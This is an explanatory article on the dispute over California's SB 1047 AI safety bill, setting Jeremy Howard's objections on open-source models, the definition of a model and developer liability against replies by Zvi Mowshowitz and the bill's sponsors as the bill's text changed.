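# Replies by SB 1047's supporters to Jeremy Howard's critique of the bill

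## What did Jeremy Howard object to in SB 1047, and who replied?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", at first defined roughly as models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A later version added a minimum cost. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, guard the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down, and check before use or release whether it could cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's Attorney General could have sued developers who broke these rules. The bill also included plans for CalCompute,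 a public computing cluster for academics and startups. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

By July 2024, lobbying over the bill was intense. Fortune (2024) described a fight between AI safety experts and some leading tech venture capitalists, which Wiener compared to the gang war in *West Side Story*. Jeremy Howard, by contrast, objected as a researcher who builds AI software and gives it away. He is the chief executive of Answer.AI, a research and development lab, and wrote fastai, a widely used library for training AI models. He also co-wrote the paper that introduced ULMFiT, a method that trains a general language model and then adapts it to particular tasks. He says all of today's language models are based on that approach.

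Howard wrote for himself, not for his company. His co-founder, Eric Ries, had supplied a supportive quotation for the bill's launch, which Senator Scott Wiener's office printed among the endorsements in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Ries wanted "massive labs to take basic precautions" without burdening smaller companies.

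Three organisations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous supporters, credited the sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. The most important sponsor here is the Action Fund, a sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks founded. In 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, often explained the bill in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, was not one of the sponsors but defended the bill, while proposing several changes to its wording.

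### The technical terms

The dispute depends on a few facts about how developers make language models. A model consists of weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a short program that combines those numbers with an input, mostly by multiplying and adding. The program for Meta's Llama 3, one of the strongest freely available models of mid-2024, has fewer than 300 lines.

Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. The developer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. SB 1047's main threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the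 most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that, and Wiener's office estimated that reaching the threshold would cost over $100 million.

This long first stage produces a base model, which only predicts text. Few people use base models directly. Developers usually train them further on new material, for example to turn them into chat assistants, and this is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights instead of random ones and takes comparatively little computation. Howard estimates that the base model generally accounts for more than 99% of the total.

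Some developers, such as OpenAI, keep the weights of their main models private and sell access online. Others, such as Meta, publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune the models. Howard calls such models open source, though "open-weight" is more exact. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or control what others do with them, so a law about model safety affects open-weight developers differently from others.

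### Howard's three texts

In late April 2024 Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, sent the bill's authors a short personal submission. He called the aim of safe AI development commendable and then made four objections on behalf of open-source developers:

- The definition of "covered model" was so broad that it could take in many open models of minimal risk, and so might "inadvertently criminalize" well-meaning work.
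- A model is a general-purpose tool, like a word processor or a web browser, and its maker cannot ensure that nobody ever misuses it. If the law makes the maker liable, only large companies with legal teams will be able to build such tools.
- The duties, among them shutdowns, reports and compliance with "covered guidance" whose content might be ambiguous, would weigh most on developers without a corporation's resources.
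- Fear of legal trouble would discourage people from publishing their work at all.

The title's second claim, that the bill would *decrease* safety, depends on the fourth objection. Howard argued that open development lets more experts find and fix problems, and that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. He added that compliance costs would keep small firms out, researchers would censor themselves, and talent would leave California. He asserted most of this without support. The submission contains no estimate of compliance costs, and Howard named no existing model that the definition would cover.

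He also offered four alternatives: the state could support open-source development, promote shared standards and transparency, pay for AI expertise inside government, and regulate how AI is used in risky fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not how models are developed. His later writing on the bill centred on that last proposal.

On 17 June, Howard followed with a much longer article that made a different case. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) asked whether the bill's wording would achieve Wiener's goals, leaving aside whether those goals were right. His answer relied on a distinction between releasing and deploying a model, which the bill did not draw. In his terms, to *release* a model is to give its weights and code to someone else. To *deploy* it is to run a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, whether for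 customers or only inside the company. He argued that weights by themselves are inert numbers, so harm can come only from deployment.

Howard then argued that the bill would either cover almost no large models or block every open model above the compute threshold, depending on whether its definition of an AI model included base models. The bill defined a model as something that works out how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard reasoned that a base model does not fit this definition because it only fills in missing words, and that a product fine-tuned from it involves too little new training to reach the threshold. If a court or the legislature stretched the definition to include base models, developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, which he thought impossible for a model that any recipient can easily alter. He proposed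 replacing "model" with "system" in the bill so that its duties would attach to deployment.

He expected that if the legislature passed the bill, open development would move out of state, Republican-led states would make it a partisan cause, and Americans who wanted full access to a strong model would come to depend on Chinese ones.

Howard first complained that the definition covered too much, and seven weeks later that it covered almost nothing. The phrase about physical or virtual environments was already in the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it for a hearing on 2 April, before Howard sent his submission, so an amendment does not explain the change. He seems to have noticed the phrase's significance only later. The two complaints are partly compatible, since the second half of his dilemma is a sharper form of the April worry, but a supporter who had answered the first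 complaint had not necessarily answered the second.

Within two days of the article, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had told Howard that the wording came from AB 2885, a separate bill meant to give California law a single definition of "artificial intelligence". Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, reported that every earlier definition the drafters of AB 2885 had drawn on described a system rather than a model. He concluded that SB 1047 had borrowed a definition made for something else.

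In his 19 June post, Howard also conceded, more plainly than in his earlier texts, that a law about systems would not stop a bad actor from deliberately doing harm with a released model, and would only keep well-meaning people from doing harm by accident. He described the choice between control and access as one of values, and said he had not heard any politician take an explicit position on it.

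### Who answered him

Only Mowshowitz is known to have answered Howard by name. On 2 May he published a long Q&A about the bill that went through Howard's April submission almost item by item. He rejected Howard's reading of the definition and of developers' liability, and answered the smaller points as well. He argued that academics had nothing to fear because the duties fell only on those who trained covered models. He also argued that barriers to entry would affect only companies rich enough to train such a model, and that newcomers could copy the safety plans others published.

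Mowshowitz conceded two points. He was willing to waive the bill's fees for small businesses, and he accepted that some costs might fall harder on open models. He attributed any such difference to these models' inability to guard against dangerous uses, which he considered a reason to worry about the models rather than a defect of the bill. He welcomed one proposed alternative, government expertise, as an addition to the bill. He thought another, regulating use, could not work once dangerous capabilities were free to download, because the state could then only punish misuse afterwards or resort to mass surveillance. Howard's concession of 19 June is partly in line with this last point, although neither of his June texts mentions Mowshowitz.

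Mowshowitz did not address the June argument in the same way. He had made a shorter version of his spring case in Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, where he wrote that people who only use or modify an open model would have no duties. When Wiener narrowed the bill in early June, Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that industry pressure had pushed the senator too far, and he left other people's reactions out of the post. In *AI #69*, published within days of Howard's article, he went through the next round of changes to the bill and dismissed other people's recent writing about it as "nothing new". He named no one, so it is unclear whether he had read Howard's argument about base models.

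The bill's author and sponsors made statements that bear on Howard's objections, sometimes closely, but they addressed critics as a group rather than replying to him. Hendrycks, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, mocked a "playbook" by which opponents call a flexible standard vague, a precise one rigid, and one that regulators can update authoritarian. Wiener's open letter of May promised that open-source developers would be able to comply. Howard replied in a June article, which quotes the letter repeatedly to argue that the promise could not be kept under the bill's text. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that at a town hall the senator denied the bill would hurt open-source developers and said he would narrow it to the very largest models. His public letter of July rebutted the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August he told Lawfare that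 he had made significant changes, some in direct response to people in open source. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, likewise credited "open-source stakeholders" in general.

The bill's wording kept changing during the debate, so an answer from May does not always fit an objection from June. The table lists each text and statement with the version of the bill it concerned.

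| Version of the bill | New in that version | Howard | Supporters and legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Limited duty exemption" for models that developers could certify as lacking dangerous capabilities | Submission, late April | Mowshowitz's questions and answers, 2 May (names Howard); Wiener's open letter, 20 May |
| Early June | $100 million cost condition; fine-tuning limit of 25% of the original compute | Article, 17 June; post, 19 June | Wiener's town hall; Mowshowitz on the weakened bill |
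| Committee text, 18 June | No limited duty exemption; fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations; adjustable compute thresholds from 2027; compulsory outside audits from 2028 | None | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysis for 18 June; Mowshowitz, the same week, quoting Hendrycks; Wiener's public letter, 1 July; Wiener on Lawfare, 5 August |
| Final text, August | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance"; fine-tuning limit of $10 million; no perjury penalty; no separate Frontier Model Division | None | Calvin's overview of the 15 August amendments |

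All three of Howard's texts therefore predate the version that reached the governor, and his June articles concern wording that the Assembly committee was already revising. The Assembly passed the final bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, just before the deadline.

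## Did Howard misread which models the bill covered?

Howard did not simply misread the bill's scope in either his April or his June complaint. The April text covered no open-weight model then available, but one of its clauses could have covered much cheaper models within a few years. In June, he identified a real flaw in the wording, though it probably would not have made the bill ineffective.

### The April claim: too many models

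The April text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer, but still enough that one would reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by the benchmarks (standard tests) commonly used for leading models. Howard called this definition "extremely broad".

Mowshowitz replied in May that the bill probably covered no available model, and certainly no open-weight one. He was unsure about the largest version of Llama 3, an open model still in training. He added that the bill would only attach duties to covered models, not outlaw them.

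Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, makes it possible to check that uncertain case. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (another word for a weight) and each token (a word or part of a word). Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. The model, by then called Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

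6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38% of the bill's threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of this size. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable threshold of 10^25 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, June analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), so the model is well above the EU threshold but well below California's.

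Mowshowitz was therefore right on the plain compute test. Some confusion on Howard's part would be understandable, because the legislature's own staff described the bill's scope loosely. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 2 April, said the bill focused on "frontier models" and gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. By the Assembly staff's later estimate, all three fell well short of the threshold.

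Howard's worry had some basis in the similar-performance clause. The clause fixed the standard at the performance that 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, while better methods let developers reach any given standard with less computation each year. Mowshowitz saw this too, and wrote that by 2027 smaller models might perform as well as the then unreleased GPT-5 and that the law would start to apply to many more companies. Perhaps none of them could honestly claim the exemption for models without dangerous capabilities. He accepted that breadth would eventually become a reasonable concern, but he did not think the definition was too broad, because a cheaper model with the same abilities can do the same damage.

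That reply works only if general performance is a good guide to danger. The Assembly committee's staff were less sure of this, and thought that models at the 10^26 level might "end up being completely harmless" and that models trained with a tenth as much compute might one day prove dangerous.

### The $100 million floor

In early June Wiener narrowed the definition. The new text dropped the similar-performance clause and required both more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing.

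Howard had reason to fear that the April text would cover more models as training became cheaper. The June text would instead cover fewer, because 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million. The committee's amendments of 18 June allowed a state agency to change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. In his August *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz predicted with great confidence that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027. If he was right, lowering the compute threshold would not bring more models under the law, and the agency could in practice only exempt more of them. The committee's staff had already acknowledged the drawback: if models below the $100 million threshold turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law.

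Two of the strongest open-weight models released over the following year, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, show how much the change mattered. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only the active parameters count in the calculation. The figures come from the companies' own technical reports.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
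|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |

DeepSeek reported that its model, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, beat it on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computation. It estimated that training cost about $5.6 million, roughly one eighteenth of the bill's floor. If progress had continued at a similar rate, the April clause would soon have covered models that cost a few million dollars to train. The final bill would not have covered either Chinese model.

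### Small firms, researchers and talent

Howard's April warnings about costs for small firms, researchers accidentally triggering the law, and the loss of talent also depend on which models the bill covered.

Mowshowitz's reply that the duties fell only on those who trained covered models is strong with the $100 million floor in place. A company that can afford to spend that much on computing is hardly a small business, and it would not do so by accident. Mowshowitz also thought that the paperwork would cost little compared with the training. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a general defence of the bill, adds that developers could have designed the details of their own safety plans. The reply was weaker in April, before the floor was added, because a startup with an unusually efficient training method might not have known whether its model would count as "similar"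 to a hypothetical model from 2024.

One cost that Howard feared, auditing, did grow as the bill advanced. The March text called for audits only "as appropriate", and the June amendments made outside audits compulsory from 2028. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), moved the start to 2026 and required an audit every year. But only developers of covered models would have had to pay for these audits.

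The bill did place duties on one other group, the operators of very large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep records of that customer's use. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Few universities own one that large. The June text also expressly allowed operators to give academic institutions free or discounted access.

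The bill could still have hurt small firms and researchers indirectly. Most of them build on models that larger companies release, so they would have suffered if the law had discouraged Meta from publishing its next model, even though it imposed no duties on them. Mowshowitz conceded this in August but argued that the law would hold back a release only if the model were too dangerous to publish. Howard's June article describes another possible harm to research. He expected national or academic collaborations to train some of the large open models of the future, and thought that Stanford and the University of California would be unable to join them. A consortium might be able to afford a covered model even though a single university laboratory never could. However, Howard named no such project, and his prediction relied on the assumption that open developers could not comply with the bill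 at all.

Mowshowitz thought California's taxes gave talented people a far better reason to leave than this bill did. He also found it odd that critics assumed a company could escape the law by moving. Neither man offered evidence about what developers would do, and the question was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

### The June claim: almost no models

The bill's compute and cost criteria applied only to an "artificial intelligence model", which it defined as a system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments".

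Howard argued in June that a base model, which only predicts words, met the bill's compute threshold but did not influence environments, while a product fine-tuned from it did influence them but fell below the threshold. He read the phrase about environments strictly because he reasoned that the drafters must have included it for a purpose, and it seemed to him to exclude general-purpose computing tools with no particular effect on anything.

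### Where the wording came from

Howard says SB 1047 took its definition from AB 2885, but the legislative record suggests a less direct history. The March text of SB 1047 already had a definition that included the phrase about environments. The Senate Judiciary Committee revised that definition with Wiener and others, and its analysis describes the revised definition as the start of an effort to harmonise the legislature's many AI bills. AB 2885 was part of the same effort. Both bills drew on a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. The EU's AI Act also follows the OECD's wording closely.

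Howard was right about the more important point, that the drafters of these earlier definitions were describing systems. The Senate analysis has "Systems Act" in its title, although the bill's name was the "Models Act". The staff seem to have treated "system" and "model" as near synonyms.

Later research supports Howard. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) examined 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's, and that definitions of AI systems are about twice as common as definitions of AI models. They list influence on physical or virtual environments among the features of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system also has other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.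 By that standard, SB 1047's definition of a model describes a system.

This kind of confusion can matter in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the application's developers, not with the underlying model.

### Can a word predictor influence an environment?

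A definition written for systems might still cover base models, and the documents behind this one suggest that producing text is enough to qualify. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2885, says the phrase about environments excludes an AI that "floats in a vacuum" and affects nothing around it. It says the word "virtual" brings in AI whose effects are purely digital, such as software that recommends social media posts. Like those recommendations, a paragraph from a language model is content on a screen.

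The OECD's original is more explicit, listing "predictions" and "content" among the outputs that can influence an environment, and a base model literally produces predictions. The Senate Judiciary Committee left these examples out of its version because it considered them unnecessary, not to narrow the rule. The same analysis quotes draft regulations from California's privacy agency, which use almost identical wording and then name large language models that create text as an example of artificial intelligence.

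All these examples involve something in operation, whereas a base model's weights only sit on a disk. Howard could raise this in reply, but it is equally true of a chat assistant's weights. And a base model's output can influence someone who runs the model and reads it, just as a chatbot's can. The difference between base and fine-tuned models therefore does not support his case. On 19 June he reached a stronger argument, that the definition describes running systems and so fits no model at all.

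The rest of the bill counts against that version. It required precautions before training began, when no running system could exist, and it treated the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident. The June committee text also described covered models created "by fine-tuning a covered model", which implies that the original model, often a base model, can itself be covered. It listed a covered model "combined with other software" as a separate item, so a model did not need surrounding software to be covered. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a statute with nothing to regulate, and Howard's would have come close to that.

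The second step of his argument, which requires counting only the last stage of training, is also doubtful. Coverage under the bill depended on how much computing power was used to train a model. A chat assistant's weights come from its whole training, including the long first stage, so it is natural to count all of it, at least when one company carried out both stages. Still, the text did not expressly settle the point, and a company facing large penalties would have had a reason to argue for Howard's reading.

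### What later drafters did with the wording

The Assembly committee reworded the definition on 18 June, the day after Howard's article. It now said that a model "can" infer how to generate such outputs, instead of that it "infers" how. The new wording matched an April change to AB 2885 and kept the phrase about environments, which Howard had warned against deleting.

The bill had changed again by August. The final text in AGORA applies the definition only to "artificial intelligence" and does not define "artificial intelligence model", the term it uses to say which models are covered. This made Howard's argument harder to defend, because readers could now take the term in its ordinary sense, as a model of the kind used in AI. The final text also expressly includes harm from a model "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Instructions are text, so the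 drafters clearly thought text could do enough damage to matter.

Mowshowitz quoted the definition in his August guide and wrote that, given the full context of the bill, it "should work fine". He gave no reasons there and did not mention Howard. The bill's other provisions suggest he was probably right, but one sentence of reassurance is a weak reply to Howard's detailed argument.

The drafters could also have avoided the problem without adopting Howard's proposal to regulate deployed systems. Sun and colleagues quote part of the definition of a model in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The quoted part refers to techniques that produce outputs from a set of inputs and includes no condition about what those outputs influence, so a base model easily fits it.

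In September 2025, Newsom signed a later California bill, SB 53, which sets transparency rules for developers of the most advanced models. The analysis of that bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives a definition of "artificial intelligence model" that opens with the same words as SB 1047's. The enacted law keeps the whole wording, including the phrase about physical or virtual environments, and applies it to models, so the legislature evidently did not think the phrase excluded them.

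SB 53, however, settles both steps of Howard's argument. It regulates "foundation models", which it defines by their broad training data, the generality of their output and their adaptability to many tasks. That definition comes close to describing a base model. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, and the count expressly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A company can therefore no longer argue that its finished product involved too little new training to count. This closes the gap Howard described, though nothing in the record shows that the drafters had him in mind.

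The new law also protects small firms differently, with a revenue threshold instead of a minimum training cost. To spare smaller startups, the Assembly committee added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a "large developer", and the enacted version raised it to $500 million. The heaviest duties therefore depend on a company's revenue as well as the computation used to train its model, so a startup that trained a frontier model would avoid them until its revenue passed the threshold.

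## How much legal liability would the bill have created?

Howard based his argument about liability on comparing a model to a word processor or web browser, whose maker cannot prevent all misuse. He feared that the bill could "criminalize" well-meaning work and warned that its civil penalties could discourage research.

Mowshowitz denied that the bill made developers liable for all misuse of general-purpose tools, an idea he called "essentially a hallucination", though he did not deny that such misuse happens. He said the bill created no strict liability, which is liability for harm regardless of how careful the developer was. He also said that only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, that a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions was a complete defence, and that only a short list of catastrophes counted. The bill's text supports most of this, but not his claim about good faith.

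### Strict liability and the Attorney General

Both men were arguing about the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It made developers liable for breaking its rules, and the most important rules depended on what was reasonable. Before releasing a covered model that had no exemption, a developer had to adopt "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophic misuse, and could not release it if an "unreasonable risk" remained. The bill did not impose strict liability, because a developer who did all this had broken no rule even if a criminal still misused the model.

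Some duties were stricter, such as the requirement that developers without an exemption implement all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices as well as official advice. Howard had called this guidance potentially ambiguous, which mattered because developers had to follow all of it. The final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance.

Mowshowitz was also right that the bill, as it stood in April, let only the Attorney General sue. A later version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, gave the Labor Commissioner that power too, but the final text again let only the Attorney General sue. People harmed by a model could not sue under the bill, but they kept any claims they had under other laws.

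### Good faith

The April text protected good faith only when a developer wrongly certified that a model qualified for the "limited duty exemption" for models without dangerous capabilities. If the mistake was honest, the developer had still complied with the rules on claiming the exemption, provided that it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the full set of duties.

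A developer without an exemption had no such protection. It had to take reasonable precautions, and a sincere developer could still carelessly fail to do so. Mowshowitz made much the same point elsewhere in his Q&A, in reply to Howard's concern for "well-intentioned" developers. He said that intentions were irrelevant and that what mattered was whether a developer met the requirements.

The June amendments removed the exemption, and the final text has no good-faith defence for developers. Taking care would still have helped a developer in court, but good faith alone would not have.

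### Which harms counted

The April text listed three kinds of harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human

The bill also covered other threats "of comparable severity". A model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause one of these harms and the harm would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

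The AI researcher Quintin Pope tested this list against a model that writes emails. Americans reported about $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime in 2023, and 5% of that is $625 million. Pope argued that if 5% of criminals used the best open model, they would do more than $500 million of damage with it, even if the model made their crimes no worse. Mowshowitz replied that email fraud is not an attack on critical infrastructure, and that a human who sends the emails is not an autonomous model. He also thought the "comparable severity" clause could not cover every loss above $500 million, because that would make the list's specific conditions pointless. But he wanted the bill to make this limit explicit. He wrote that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb should count, but a model that handles payroll for a company whose employee later builds such a bomb should not.

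He also objected to the comparison with a world without covered models, because if businesses came to rely on these models for everything, almost any crime would be harder without them. He proposed comparing a model with other covered models known to be safe, and the early June version made a similar change. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for the 18 June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then found the comparison too generous to developers. The staff pointed out that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the comparison with a narrower exclusion for harm from information that was already public.

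The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed in August, covered harm only if a model caused or "materially" enabled it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm done by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it.

These limits largely answer Howard's comparison. A word processor gives a terrorist drafting a letter no material help with a weapon, and neither would a model used the same way. The bill targeted models that supplied the missing expertise, which a word processor cannot do. However, every version kept the clause on comparable harms, so the list of harms was never completely closed.

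### Fines, injunctions and damages

Mowshowitz wrote that a developer who broke the rules faced a civil penalty proportional to the model's training cost, and "that is it". But a court could also order a developer to shut down a model or delete its weights, and could award damages to people harmed. Elsewhere in the same Q&A, he acknowledged that compensation for actual harm could go beyond the fines.

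The June analysis describes the same penalties as the April text. The August amendments changed when they applied.

| | April text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the market price of the training compute |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of the same cost | 30% of the same price |
| Fine possible before any harm or imminent danger | Yes | No |
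| Injunction possible before any harm or imminent danger | No | Yes |
| Damages, including punitive damages | Yes | Yes |
| Perjury for false certifications | Yes | No |

For a model that just met the final bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum fine would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Damages had no such cap, so after a catastrophe that cost $500 million, compensation could have been many times larger than the fine.

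Brookings called the August change the most significant amendment to the bill and reported that the AI company Anthropic had asked for it. Its article overstated the change by saying that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. Under the final text, the Attorney General could still seek an injunction for any violation before anyone came to harm. A violation could also be fined without a critical harm if it caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

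Howard's worry about civil penalties had a stronger basis in the spring, when the bill would have let the state fine a developer for a faulty safety plan that had hurt nobody.

### Would compliance have protected developers from other lawsuits?

Mowshowitz suggested that the bill might even reduce developers' liability. If a model helped cause a catastrophe, he reasoned, the victims would sue under existing law whether or not SB 1047 passed. A developer that had complied with the bill could then argue that it had met its obligations. He did not know how well this argument would work, but noted that similar ones had succeeded in other industries.

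The bill's wording weakens this suggestion. The June analysis listed a clause that made the bill's duties "cumulative" with duties under other law. Under this clause, nothing in the bill relieved anyone of those other duties or limited anyone's existing rights and remedies. The clause was already in the April text when Mowshowitz wrote, and it stayed in the bill until the end. A developer could not have had a lawsuit dismissed merely by showing it had complied with SB 1047.

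Complying with the bill could still have helped a company in court, since testing its model thoroughly and following a good safety plan would have made it easier to persuade a jury that it had been careful. But the plan could also have hurt a company that ignored it, because the final bill required developers to publish a redacted copy, which any victim's lawyer could read. By August, Mowshowitz himself read the bill as still allowing people harmed by a model to sue, and expected its transparency rules to help them.

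### Perjury

Howard's word "criminalize" had one basis in the April text. Breaking the safety rules was a civil matter, but developers had to submit certifications to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Developers claiming an exemption for a model had to certify why it qualified. Developers of other covered models had to certify every year that they had complied, with a signature from the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

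Some opponents made much stronger claims about liability than Howard did. Brookings reports that the startup incubator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". To be convicted of perjury in California, a person must have wilfully stated as true something they knew was false. Wiener pointed out in his July letter that a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury if the person who signed it believed it.

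Mowshowitz added that prosecutors almost never bring perjury cases. He counted 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year among more than 80,000 federal criminal cases, or at most about one in 200. For California in 2022, he reported nine convictions for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco. The Northern District is a federal court district, so the California figure also appears to count federal cases. Perjury under SB 1047 would have been a state crime, so these numbers are only indirect evidence of how often California would have prosecuted it. The legal definition of perjury is a better answer to Howard than the statistics, because it protects honest developers even if a prosecutor is eager to bring charges.

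The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, the only new criminal risk that the bill created for developers. A senior officer still had to sign an annual statement of compliance, but according to Brookings, a lie in it would have brought only the state's usual civil liability for false statements to the government. Brookings doubted that removing the penalty would make much practical difference, because perjury convictions are so rare.

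### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Howard's June article relied on the premise that nobody can "reasonably guarantee" that a model is safe. The bill never used the word "guarantee", but one of its early standards came close to requiring one. To claim an exemption under the April text, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. Developers without an exemption needed a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against such capabilities or the harm they could do.

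Reasonable assurance is a term from auditing. Mowshowitz, using a definition from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, explained it as a high level of confidence short of certainty. Brookings quotes a later version of the bill as stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and criticises opponents who still claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe.

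Even this lower standard might have been very hard to meet. Mowshowitz conceded that giving such assurance "seems hard", because no developer knew how to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He proposed assuming that users would break the safeguards, and testing what the model could do without them. On that basis, he thought he could give assurance for every model then publicly available, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. He was less sure about their successors, and accepted that assurance might one day become impossible for a highly capable model offered to everyone.

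Mowshowitz and Howard therefore disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Howard thought the rule should be rejected because developers could not give the assurance it required. Mowshowitz thought the rule existed for exactly that situation, since a developer that cannot rule out a catastrophe should change its plans. But if the tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, the rule could also hold back a harmless model, and he had no way to show how often that would happen.

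The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. California already applied it to everyone. As the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its April analysis, the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The final bill listed four things for a court to consider:

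- the quality of the developer's safety plan
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the plan and its use compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

None of these was decisive. The new standard, reasonable care, depends on how a developer behaved, so a careful developer can meet it even if they cannot vouch for the result. This makes Howard's premise much weaker. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more predictable in court, because judges have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

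### Did the bill add anything to existing law?

If developers already owed reasonable care, the final bill might have added little liability. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defended roughly this view in August on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. His main opponent was Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center and an early critic of the bill.

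Calvin argued that the bill mostly reminded executives of a duty they already had and made it more specific. He acknowledged that "reasonable care" was vague, which he considered both a weakness and a strength. He stressed that Meta would not have to guarantee its models and would not be strictly liable for what others did with them.

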